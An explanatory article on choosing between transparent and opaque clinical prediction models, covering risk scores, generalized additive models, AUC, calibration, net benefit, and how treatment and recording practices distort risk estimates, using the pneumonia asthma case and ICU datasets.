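# Choosing Between Transparent and More Accurate Models in Clinical Prediction

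## Clinical risk models and how they are judged

A clinical prediction model estimates how likely a patient is to have an outcome such as death in hospital or readmission within 30 days. It uses findings already in the record, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A hospital can choose a transparent model, whose whole calculation a person can read and check, or an opaque one, which is too complex to read in full but may score higher on past records. Choosing between them requires knowing how each turns findings into a probability and what the scores measure.

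### Logistic regression and log-odds

Many bedside models start from logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up a contribution from each finding. It cannot add probabilities directly, because the sum could pass 100%, so it adds log-odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9, and the natural logarithm of one ninth is −2.197. The model has the form

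log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where p is the predicted probability, each x is a finding, β₀ is a starting value and every other β is a coefficient, the number by which the model multiplies that finding. For a yes-or-no finding coded as 1 or 0, the coefficient is simply the amount that the finding adds. The total converts back to a probability by

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)).

A patient who starts at a log-odds of −2.197 has a 10% probability of the outcome. A finding with a coefficient of 1.0 raises the total to −1.197 and the probability to 1 / (1 + e^1.197), or about 23%. The same coefficient raises a probability of 50% to 73%, and one of 0.7% to 1.8%. The change in probability depends on where the patient starts, but adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a standard reference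 on transparent models, mistakenly describes a set of findings that adds more than 1.5 to the log-odds as tripling a patient's odds of readmission, when e^1.5 is about 4.5.

### Points scores

A risk score lets clinicians estimate a patient's risk without computing logarithms. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2019) describe the usual way to build one, which is to select a few predictors, fit a logistic regression, scale the coefficients and round them to whole numbers. *AutoScore* (2020), a program that builds such scores from electronic records, scales the coefficients by dividing each one by the smallest, so that the weakest finding is worth one point.

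Other scores set the size of a point by something clinicians already have a feel for. The SweDen score, which *Patient-oriented risk score for predicting death 1 year after myocardial infarction* describes, defines one point as five years of ageing. Its coefficient for age is 0.0780 per year, which makes a point worth 0.390. A 78-year-old belongs to the 75–79 band, whose midpoint of 77 lies 20 years above the midpoint of the youngest band, and 0.0780 × 20 / 0.390 comes to 4 points. Diabetes has a coefficient of 0.515, which is 1.3 points and rounds to 1. (These coefficients are log hazards from a model of survival over time, not log-odds, but the conversion works the same way.)

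The total then has to be converted back into a probability. One way is to fit a second logistic regression with the total as its only predictor. A 2026 paper on heart failure, *Development and Internal Validation of the Soluble ST2, Age, and Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate–Heart Failure Score*, does this and reports a starting value of −2.592, so a patient with no points has a risk of about 7%. Another way is to use a table of the rates observed at each total. CHADS2, a score for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack. Three points correspond to a 5.9% risk and six to 18.2%. A panel of experts chose the CHADS2 points, and data were used only to estimate the risks, so a points score need not come from a regression.

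Rounding takes a third of a point off the SweDen score for every patient with diabetes. Ustun and Rudin warn that scaling and rounding can worsen the agreement between predicted and actual risk in ways that are hard to correct afterwards. Their method avoids this by searching directly for the best whole-number points.

### Risk curves

Logistic regression has a stiffer limitation: each finding acts along a straight line. One more degree of body temperature adds the same amount at 34°C as at 40°C, which is medically absurd, since both cold and fever are bad signs. Modellers can get round this by cutting a measurement into bands, as points scores do. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each straight line with a curve that it learns from the data:

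log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a risk curve, with the predictor's value on the horizontal axis and the amount the model adds to or subtracts from the log-odds at that value on the vertical axis. Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line.

In the pneumonia model built by Caruana and colleagues, each predictor's curve averages zero across the training patients, so a value above zero means more risk of death than average for that predictor. This also lets a modeller delete a curve that turns out to be wrong without shifting the average prediction. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 from age 18 to 50, then climbs slowly, crosses zero at around 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. About one in ten patients in the records died, so the model's starting value is close to −2.2 in log-odds. With every other curve at zero, a 40-year-old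 would have a predicted risk of about 8% and an 86-year-old about 14%. On the temperature curve, risk is low from 36°C to 40°C, somewhat higher below that range and much higher above 40.5°C.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a generalized additive model (GAM) that learns its curves from very small decision trees, as *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes. Each tree uses a single predictor. The program cycles through the predictors, correcting a little of the remaining error at each step. The steps are small enough that the order of the predictors makes no difference. At the end, the program combines all the trees for each predictor into one curve. To make a prediction, it looks up the patient's value on each curve and adds the results.

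A sum of separate curves cannot represent how the effect of one finding depends on another. An EBM can therefore add terms for pairs of predictors, each shown as a heat map. In the pneumonia model, the term for age and cancer shows risk rising with age among patients without cancer, while among patients with cancer, risk is highest in the youngest. The model includes only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs because the procedure fits the single curves first, then keeps only the pairs that explain most of what those curves leave unexplained.

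This sort of transparency has a practical limit. The readmission model that Caruana and colleagues built by the same method has more than 4,000 terms, and nobody will study them all. But a clinician can sort the terms for one patient by size and read the largest.

### Opaque models and explanations after the fact

Large tree ensembles and neural networks do not keep each predictor's contribution separate. A decision tree splits patients by a series of conditions, such as age above 70 and then low blood pressure. A random forest averages hundreds of deep trees, while boosted trees (XGBoost and LightGBM are common programs) add hundreds in sequence, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Because a single tree can combine many predictors, these ensembles cannot be reduced to curves as the trees in an EBM can. A neural network passes the findings through layers of weighted sums, with a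 non-linear step after each layer, and may hold thousands or millions of weights. Even someone who can see every number in either kind of model cannot read off the effect of, say, a raised potassium level, because it depends on everything else about the patient.

LIME and SHAP are the most widely used methods for explaining an opaque model's predictions. LIME fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around one patient, while SHAP divides one prediction into a share for each predictor. Both produce post-hoc explanations, which are separate calculations, made after the prediction, that approximate or summarize the model. Nori and colleagues therefore keep "glassbox" models apart from "blackbox" explanation methods in their software. Redrawing a risk curve in an EBM changes the predictions because the curve is part of the calculation, whereas editing a SHAP chart leaves the model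 unchanged because the chart only describes it.

### Ranking patients: AUC and the precision-recall area

Studies that compare the two kinds of model nearly always report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Suppose two of ten patients died, and a model ranked them first and fourth for risk. Pairing each patient who died with each of the eight survivors gives 16 pairs. The patient ranked first outranks all eight survivors and the one ranked fourth outranks six, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average.

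The precision-recall area is based on the same ranking. Precision is the share of flagged patients who had the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flagged. If staff flag only the top patient, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. To catch both deaths, they must flag four patients, and precision falls to 0.5. A common way to estimate the area is to average the precision at each death, which gives 0.75 here. The chance level is the prevalence of the outcome, 0.2 in this example, rather than 0.5.

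Some researchers prefer the precision-recall plot for rare outcomes because precision depends on prevalence. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example with 20 cases in which a model correctly identifies 60% of the positives and 60% of the negatives. If ten of the cases are positive, the model's precision is 0.6. If only five are positive, precision falls to 0.33, so two in three alarms are false, although sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

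The precision-recall area is not generally a better measure than the AUC when an outcome is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that correcting any one misordered pair of neighbours in the ranking raises the AUC by the same amount, whereas the precision-recall area rises more when the pair is near the top. The precision-recall area therefore gives least weight to patients who died despite low scores, the mistakes that matter most to a hospital worried about missing deaths. It can also favour groups in which the outcome is more common. In simulations with one group at 5% prevalence and another at 1%, selecting models by precision-recall area improved ranking mainly in the 5% group, and under one procedure made it worse in the 1% group. Tests on four real datasets supported this finding where prevalence differed substantially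 between groups, but gave mixed results where it did not. The precision-recall area is still useful for a rare outcome, but it should be interpreted relative to the prevalence and never compared across datasets with different death rates.

### Calibration

Both areas depend only on the order of the predicted probabilities, not on their values. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. A model that gives 100 patients a 10% risk of death is well calibrated at that level if about 10 of them die, but not if 20 do.

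A model can rank patients very well and still give inaccurate probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 among 894 women, but 434 of them had cancer, 23% more than the roughly 353 its probabilities implied. In the paper's more extreme example, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged but makes women who are almost certain to have cancer appear to be at negligible risk.

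Poor calibration can do a lot of damage even when two models have almost the same AUC. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a validation of two British cardiovascular risk models in two million patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the usual 20% treatment threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham would select 206, so a buyer who compared only AUCs would have chosen the model that selects nearly twice as many men for treatment.

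Poor calibration is often repairable. A hospital can fit a small logistic regression that maps the model's log-odds to local outcomes, which corrects the probabilities without changing how the model ranks patients. The hospital needs enough local records to detect poor calibration, and one suggested minimum for a precise calibration curve is 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. The problem can also go unnoticed if nobody measures calibration, and *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of cardiac surgery models, reports that machine-learning studies in medicine omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

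### Net benefit

A ranking measure and a calibration plot still do not settle whether using a model would do patients any good. Net benefit addresses that by counting the decisions that follow from it. Clinicians first choose a threshold probability t above which they would act, and then

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

where N is the number of patients. The threshold carries the value judgement. A doctor who would act at a 10% risk accepts nine needless interventions for each useful one, so each false positive counts as one ninth of a true positive.

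*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) uses a hypothetical group of 100 men who are candidates for prostate biopsy, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. A new blood marker flags 72 men, including 22 of those with cancer. At a 10% threshold, biopsy for everyone has a net benefit of 0.25 − 0.75/9 = 0.167, and biopsy only for men the marker flags has a net benefit of 0.22 − 0.50/9 = 0.164. Using the marker is slightly worse because it misses three cancers, even though it spares 25 men a needless biopsy. At a 20% threshold, where a false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive, using the marker is better, with a net benefit of 0.095 against 0.0625 for biopsy for everyone.

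Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a value of 0.164 is equivalent to finding 16.4 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. A model with a high AUC may add little net benefit, as ADNEX shows. At a 10% threshold, it produced 414 true positives and 164 false positives among the 894 women, a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for all of them would have had a net benefit of 0.43, because nearly half had cancer and the threshold was low. The same AUC could add far more in a population where the default decision is poor.

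### The Glasgow Coma Scale and the intensive care datasets

The Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS), a predictor in long-established intensive care severity scores such as APACHE and SAPS, measures consciousness by three responses: eye opening, scored 1 to 4; speech, scored 1 to 5; and movement, scored 1 to 6. The total runs from 3, for a patient who does not respond at all, to 15, for one who is fully alert. Patients with different responses can have the same total. For example, a patient with open eyes, no speech and a movement score of 5 has a GCS of 10, and so does a patient who opens their eyes only to pain, speaks in stray words and has the same movement score.

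Much of the evidence about transparent and opaque models comes from two public collections of intensive care records. MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) holds anonymized records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The widely used MIMIC-III covers 46,520 patients admitted between 2001 and 2012, and MIMIC-IV extends the collection to later years. The eICU Collaborative Research Database covers about 200,000 intensive care stays in 2014 and 2015 at more than 200 US hospitals. Researchers often train a model on MIMIC and test it on eICU, which shows whether the model has learned about illness or about how one hospital treats patients and keeps its records.

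## Deciding which risk the model should predict

A clinical model learns from the outcomes of past patients, which depended partly on how doctors treated them. Before a hospital compares models, it has to decide whether it wants to predict a patient's chance of dying with the usual care or without it. A pneumonia project in the 1990s came close to confusing the two, and its history has become a standard argument for transparent models in medicine.

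### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several US institutions studied whether a computer could predict which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted to send home as many low-risk patients as they safely could, because home treatment costs far less than hospital care and patients with mild pneumonia are usually more comfortable at home.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. Clinical experts picked 46 findings as possible predictors. The team trained the models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom 11% died. For the main measure, the team used each model to select a given share of patients as likely survivors, then counted how many of those patients had died. The results for all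 eight models were within one percentage point of one another. When about 30% of patients were selected, fewer than 1.5% of that group had died. The team estimated that distinguishing logistic regression from the other models on this measure would take about 450,000 cases on average.

Looking back in 2015, Caruana and colleagues reported the models' AUCs. The most accurate were multitask neural networks, which learn to predict several related outcomes at once. On one dataset the network's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but on the 14,199 patients its lead was only about 0.02.

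The larger gap, about 0.09, is poor evidence that readable models are inaccurate. It matches the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where the network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774 on 686 test patients. A model made of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851 on the same patients, which was not significantly different from the network's score. Logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients but 0.774 when trained on all 1,601, and the researchers suspected that their procedure for selecting variables caused the drop. Much of the gap may therefore come from one badly fitted regression.

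A rule learned by another program in the project, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, kept the neural network from being used. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), by Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, describes that program, which learned if-then rules, as a way to find patients for whom outpatient treatment would be safe.

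Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team showed the rule to the project's doctors, who decided that the pattern was probably real. They reasoned that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals usually admitted them, often straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The team had not tested this explanation.

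A hospital that used such a model to decide admissions might have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care. The team dropped the neural network and used logistic regression instead. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, with a negative coefficient for asthma, but the team could see that coefficient and could set it to zero or make it positive.

The asthma problem could have been fixed in the network. Caruana and colleagues mention retraining it without asthma patients, removing the asthma variable, or relabelling the asthma patients as deaths. They say they abandoned the network because they feared it had learned other patterns that nobody had seen. For example, doctors may also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, in which case the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending pregnant women home. The team had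 not seen even the asthma pattern in the network itself, but inferred that it was there because the rules and the regression both contained it.

### What a readable model found in the same records

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the 14,199 patients' records, using the original training and test split. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, a random forest 0.846 and boosted trees 0.849. A GAM had an AUC of 0.854, or 0.857 with two-predictor terms added. Both versions of the GAM, which are readable, ranked patients at least as well as the opaque forest and boosted trees, but all five AUCs were within 0.02 of each other. The researchers did not retrain a neural network, but Caruana later described the new model as equal to the best of the old networks.

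The GAM also contained the asthma pattern, and it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients reach care sooner and receive more of it. Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease to these conditions. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the same dataset, chest pain was associated with more than 30% lower odds of death, asthma with 20% lower odds and chronic lung disease with 18% lower odds, after adjusting for the other recorded findings.

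The chest pain result may have a different explanation. In the 1997 paper, Cooper and colleagues list the finding as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If that is what hospital staff recorded, the patients who had it may have been people whose pneumonia hurt enough to bring them in early, rather than heart patients already known to a doctor. A clinician reading the model can see that the term looks odd, but needs to know how staff recorded the finding to work out why.

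### Observed risk and untreated risk

The asthma pattern follows from simple arithmetic. Take all the patients with a given finding, and let q be the share of them who received some treatment. Their death rate in the records is the average of the rates in the treated and the untreated, weighted by the size of each group:

observed risk = q × treated risk + (1 − q) × untreated risk

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose hospitals give intensive treatment to nearly all pneumonia patients with asthma and to half of those without it.

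| Patients | Share treated (q) | Treated risk | Untreated risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 0.95 | 5% | 25% | 6% |
| Without asthma | 0.50 | 8% | 14% | 11% |

For patients with asthma, the sum is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%. For the others, it is 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 14% = 11%. Without treatment, asthma roughly doubles the odds of death, which corresponds to a logistic regression coefficient of about +0.72. A regression fitted to the observed deaths would instead give asthma a coefficient of about −0.66. A million more records of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not move it toward +0.72.

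The reversal can occur only if asthma patients' risk with treatment is below the 11% observed in other patients, because the average of the treated and untreated risks can't be lower than both. With these figures, hospitals must also treat more than 70% of the asthma patients.

Suppose a hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk under 8%. The asthma patients, whose predicted risk is 6%, go home, q falls from 0.95 to 0, and their deaths rise from 60 to 250 per 1,000. A test on past records could not have revealed this danger, because the 6% prediction was perfectly calibrated while doctors kept admitting these patients.

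As q in the formula approaches 1, untreated patients disappear from the data. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the example of a hospital that gives a daily aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. Its records include none of these patients without aspirin, so no model can learn from them what the aspirin prevents.

Estimating the untreated risk is even harder in practice because doctors choose whom to treat. The untreated risk in the formula is the death rate among patients who went untreated. It equals the risk the treated patients would have faced without treatment only if the two groups were equally ill to begin with. If doctors leave the mildest cases untreated, this rate understates the danger of withholding treatment from everyone else.

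Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that their plan assumed a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They could not check this because their database held only inpatients. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would provide the ideal data, but they judged it unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home.

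The later dataset included patients treated at home, but the analysis still relied on the same assumption. The 2005 network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and only five of those had a dire outcome. But doctors had treated 132 of the 394 in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not know how those patients would have fared at home. Their estimate that the model could save the United States about $1.5 billion a year (in 1994 dollars) assumes that the outcomes would have been the same at home. As direct support, they cite one controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. The assumption may well hold for most low-risk patients and still be badly wrong for a particular group, such as people with asthma.

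### Why an insurer and a triage desk need different models

The 6% figure for asthma is correct for an insurer that sets premiums and reserves, because the insurer needs to know how many customers with asthma and pneumonia will die given the care that hospitals actually provide. "Correcting" the asthma term would make the insurer's forecasts worse. In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the unedited pneumonia model correct for actuarial use but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

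The two uses differ in whether acting on the prediction changes the care that the predicted risk depends on. An insurer's forecast doesn't change q, whereas a triage decision sets it. Observed risk therefore also suits a manager planning beds or a regulator comparing hospitals' death rates. (The company that compiled the 14,199 records did so mainly to produce hospital death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were.) Observed risk is unsafe for deciding who can go without a treatment that past patients with the same findings received.

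Untreated risk is closer to what triage needs, but the case for admitting a patient depends on how much admission would lower the risk. In the invented example, admission lowers it by 20 percentage points for a patient with asthma and by 6 for a patient without it. A dying patient whom hospital care cannot help may have an untreated risk of 90% and gain nothing from admission. A model built for triage would therefore give two probabilities, one for treatment in hospital and one for treatment outside it. Cooper and colleagues said in 1997 that they planned to build such models from records that covered both settings.

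The choice of outcome can also make predicted risk depend on treatment decisions. The 2005 study defined a dire outcome as death within 30 days, severe complications, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. Of the 79 test patients with a dire outcome, 27 met the definition only because of an intensive care admission. If doctors readily send a certain kind of patient to intensive care, that practice can raise those patients' predicted risk under this definition. If the outcome is death alone and the care works, the same practice lowers their predicted risk. Asthma could therefore seem harmful in one model and protective in another at the same hospital.

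### Jumps and peaks at round numbers

Treatment has the same effect on the risk associated with numerical measurements, where it shows up as a sudden drop in the risk curve. Doctors often begin a treatment when a laboratory value passes a round number. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk on either side of such a threshold is close to 20% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat one in ten patients just below the threshold, the observed risk there is 19%. If they treat nine in ten just above it, the observed risk there is 11%. The observed risk therefore falls by eight points across the threshold, although the patients on either side are almost equally ill.

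Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight versions of this process, combining four assumptions about how a treatment helps, such as flattening the risk or lowering the measurement, with two about how strictly doctors follow the threshold. When the threshold is too high and doctors follow it strictly, the observed risk curve climbs too far and then drops suddenly. When they follow it more loosely, the curve has a hump instead, peaking near the threshold and then declining as the measurement gets worse.

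The researchers then found both shapes in real records by fitting EBMs to the pneumonia data and to three successive versions of MIMIC, which together span several decades. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, gave the clearest hump. The APACHE II score assigns more risk as creatinine rises, but in MIMIC-IV mortality was highest at moderately raised levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply beyond them. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, rose steeply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. The hump was more pronounced in MIMIC-IV than in MIMIC-III, as one would expect if treatment of the worst cases had improved.

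Sodium showed a similar pattern in all three versions. Risk was lowest in the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L and rose on both sides, but it began to fall again at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk of death than patients at 145, probably because of the extra water and electrolytes that staff gave to patients with very high sodium. A hospital that used the curve to allocate treatment would direct it away from the patients it was helping most.

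Some of these effects have weakened over time. In the oldest version of MIMIC, risk rose sharply as blood urea nitrogen, another kidney measure, went from 20 to 35 mg/dL, but the rise is much smaller in later versions. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 have smoothed out, though one at 80 remains. A model trained on old records may therefore reflect habits that doctors have since changed.

To find such places automatically, Lengerich and colleagues used two tests. The test for a jump compares the learned curve f with a copy, f*, in which a straight line replaces the step at the threshold:

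T = log P(outcomes | f) − log P(outcomes | f*)

A large T means the step fits the deaths and survivals much better than a gradual slope does. The test for a reversal checks for points where the curve's slope changes sign. For both tests, the researchers refitted the model on 100 random resamples of the patients to see whether the step or reversal persists or comes from a handful of cases.

They searched only for reversals that form a peak and ignored dips. Biology would lead us to expect dips, since many measurements have a healthy middle range with danger on both sides. A peak in risk at a middling value is much harder to explain biologically, but a treatment that starts at a threshold produces one. In the pneumonia data, the creatinine curve has both a dip around the healthy value of 1 mg/dL and a suspicious peak around 3.5 mg/dL, where two common severity scores place a cut-off.

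A peak in the risk curve is only a reason to investigate. People on long-term dialysis often have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, so some of the decline in risk beyond 5 mg/dL may reflect their chronic condition rather than how well the hospital treated them. Recording habits can also distort a curve, as when staff score a sedated patient as comatose on the GCS. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that their model of treatment is simplified, that intensive care may not represent other settings, and that some jumps may come from sparse data. They say only prospective studies could establish that the thresholds cause the excess deaths.

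Not every transparent model would show these shapes. Logistic regression, limited to straight lines, cannot represent a peak. When Caruana and colleagues fitted the pneumonia data with splines, which are smooth curves, they lost detail that the tree-based curves had captured, including small jumps in the age curve at 67 and 86. They wondered whether retirement and a change of insurance explained the first jump, and whether the second arose because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, though they allowed that the second might be an accident of the model. A hospital that wants to find treatment effects by inspecting a model needs one flexible enough to show them.

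### Signals from the care process

A record also shows what staff were worried about, because they order tests when they suspect something. A blood count ordered at three in the morning, for example, usually means that somebody was worried about the patient. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the fact that someone had ordered the test was associated with survival, whatever the result. The researchers could compare timing with results for 174 tests, and for 118 of those, the time of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

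The amount of data on a patient is informative in the same way. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients whom anaesthetists had rated class 4 (severely ill) on a standard scale of physical health had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those rated class 1 (healthy). A study that includes only patients with plenty of data will therefore contain too many sick people.

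A model that uses signs of a doctor's suspicion, such as an order for an urgent test, may score well without being useful. If it predicts a high risk because the doctor ordered the test, the prediction only repeats what the doctor already suspected. The signal also depends on local routine. Once a hospital starts to order the same test for every new patient, the order no longer distinguishes the sick from the well, and a model that relied on it becomes less accurate even though the patients have not changed.

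Removing the signal is difficult. In the pneumonia database, a zero can mean either that a measurement was normal or that the medical record did not mention it. Caruana and colleagues found that patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen had a lower risk, and took this as a sign that doctors do not order the test for people who look well, but the coding cannot separate those patients from people with a normal result. Filling in missing values with estimates does not fully hide the pattern either. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a 2026 study of hospital laboratory records, used a neural network to fill the gaps and found that the prediction model could still partly recover which tests staff had performed. The study included control analyses to measure how much of the model's performance came from that information. Any hospital comparing a transparent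 model with an opaque one could do the same, because an opaque model with thousands of inputs has many more ways to pick up such signals, and part of its higher AUC may come from them.

### Accurate predictions that cause harm

The asthma model would have harmed patients by underestimating their risk. A model can also cause harm when it correctly predicts a bad outcome and doctors respond by withholding treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so the hospital reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond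 better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited and kept giving it to patients who did not.

A hypothetical example shows why this harm might go unnoticed. Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 40 of the fast group and 60 of the slow group survive six months, and a model that ranks slow above fast has an AUC of 0.60. After the change, the slow group still has 60 survivors, because radiotherapy did nothing for them, but the fast group has only 20. Twenty more people have died, yet the AUC has risen to 0.71. A monitoring committee that tracked only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

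Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting, with one yes-or-no predictor and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The proof holds regardless of how well the model performed on past records. In their numerical experiments, the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse, even with treatments that were beneficial on average. Conversely, if a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors then prevent the attacks, its AUC falls, and a hospital that judged it by AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

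Pneumonia triage would have gone wrong more visibly. The hospital withdraws care from patients with a low predicted risk, and if more of them then die, the model's ranking gets worse and its AUC falls. The hospital could have noticed the problem from the lower AUC, but only after those patients had died.

Calibration doesn't show whether using a model helps patients either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then it has changed no outcomes. Either doctors treat each kind of patient as they did before, or they have changed a treatment that makes no difference to those patients. A model that changes outcomes, for better or worse, should therefore lose some calibration when doctors act on it. In the radiotherapy example, survival in the fast group falls from the predicted 40% to 20%. Recalibrating the model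 to the new outcomes would make its predictions accurate again, but the patients would still not get the treatment.

As a remedy, van Amsterdam and colleagues favour measuring what happens to patients. The strongest design is a cluster randomized trial, in which researchers give randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Cooper and colleagues proposed much the same for pneumonia in 1997. For building the model, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend methods that predict the outcome under each treatment option. Their proofs do not yet cover continuous predictors or hospitals that already treated some patients and not others, as most hospitals do. Their examples still show that a good AUC after deployment does not prove that a model is safe.

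### Whether opacity was the fault

None of these problems depends on whether anyone can read the model. The observed-risk formula applies equally to a points score and a neural network. Logistic regression learned the asthma pattern, and the radiotherapy model is about as transparent as a model can be, with a single predictor whose effect any oncologist would accept. A critic could fairly say that the pneumonia project used its data to answer the wrong question and that the neural network was blamed for the mistake. Caruana partly agrees, and in his own summary of the episode he attributes the problem to the data rather than the machine learning.

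He replies that a team can correct what the model predicts only if it knows where treatment has distorted the recorded outcomes. Nobody on the project had listed asthma in advance, and the team discovered the problem because one of its models happened to consist of readable rules. Those rules did not mention chest pain or heart disease. Caruana believes the neural network had also learned patterns involving these conditions, but the team did not recognize them until it fitted a GAM to the same records some twenty years later. If he is right, the fear of unseen patterns was justified, but no one has examined the old network to confirm that it contained them.

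Caruana advises leaving the suspect findings in during training, so that each distortion collects in its own term, and then editing that term. He argues that deleting the findings first would not solve the problem. Wheezing and chronic lung disease, for example, are also among the 46 findings and often accompany asthma, so a model without the asthma variable could recover part of the pattern from them, in a form that is harder to recognize.

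This defence of transparency works best when treatment has reversed an effect. A clinician will question an effect in the wrong direction but has no reason to question one that is merely too small. If hospitals in the invented example had treated only half of the asthma patients, the observed risk would have been 15%, against 11% for the others. Asthma would then appear to raise the odds of death by about 43%, which looks reasonable, although it doubles them without treatment. Reading the model would not reveal the error, and an expert who suspected it could not work out the right value from the curve. That value has to come from a trial, or from comparable patients whom doctors treated differently. A hospital that has neither can still use its model to forecast deaths under current care, but it has little basis for withholding treatment because of a low prediction.

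## Checking how the Glasgow Coma Scale was recorded

Treatment can distort a risk curve even when every value in the record is correct. Differences in how hospitals and their staff record the same condition can also distort it. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (van Schaik, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting error documentation bias and uses the Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS) as an example. Doctors agree that risk should fall as the GCS score rises, so a curve that rises anywhere is a reason to check how staff recorded the scores.

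### Which way the risk should run

A low GCS score means the brain is barely responding, whether from injury, lack of oxygen, poisoning or severe illness elsewhere in the body. *Ambulance patients with altered level of consciousness* followed people in the North Denmark Region whose consciousness was impaired when an ambulance reached them between 2017 and 2021. Within 30 days, 59.8% of those with a first score of 3 had died, compared with 32.0% of those scoring 4 to 8, 20.6% of those scoring 9 to 13 and 10.2% of those scoring 14. Adjusting for age, sex and the reason for the emergency call increased the difference between scores of 3 and 14. Ambulance crews usually take the first score before anyone has given a sedative, so these figures probably reflect the patients' own condition.

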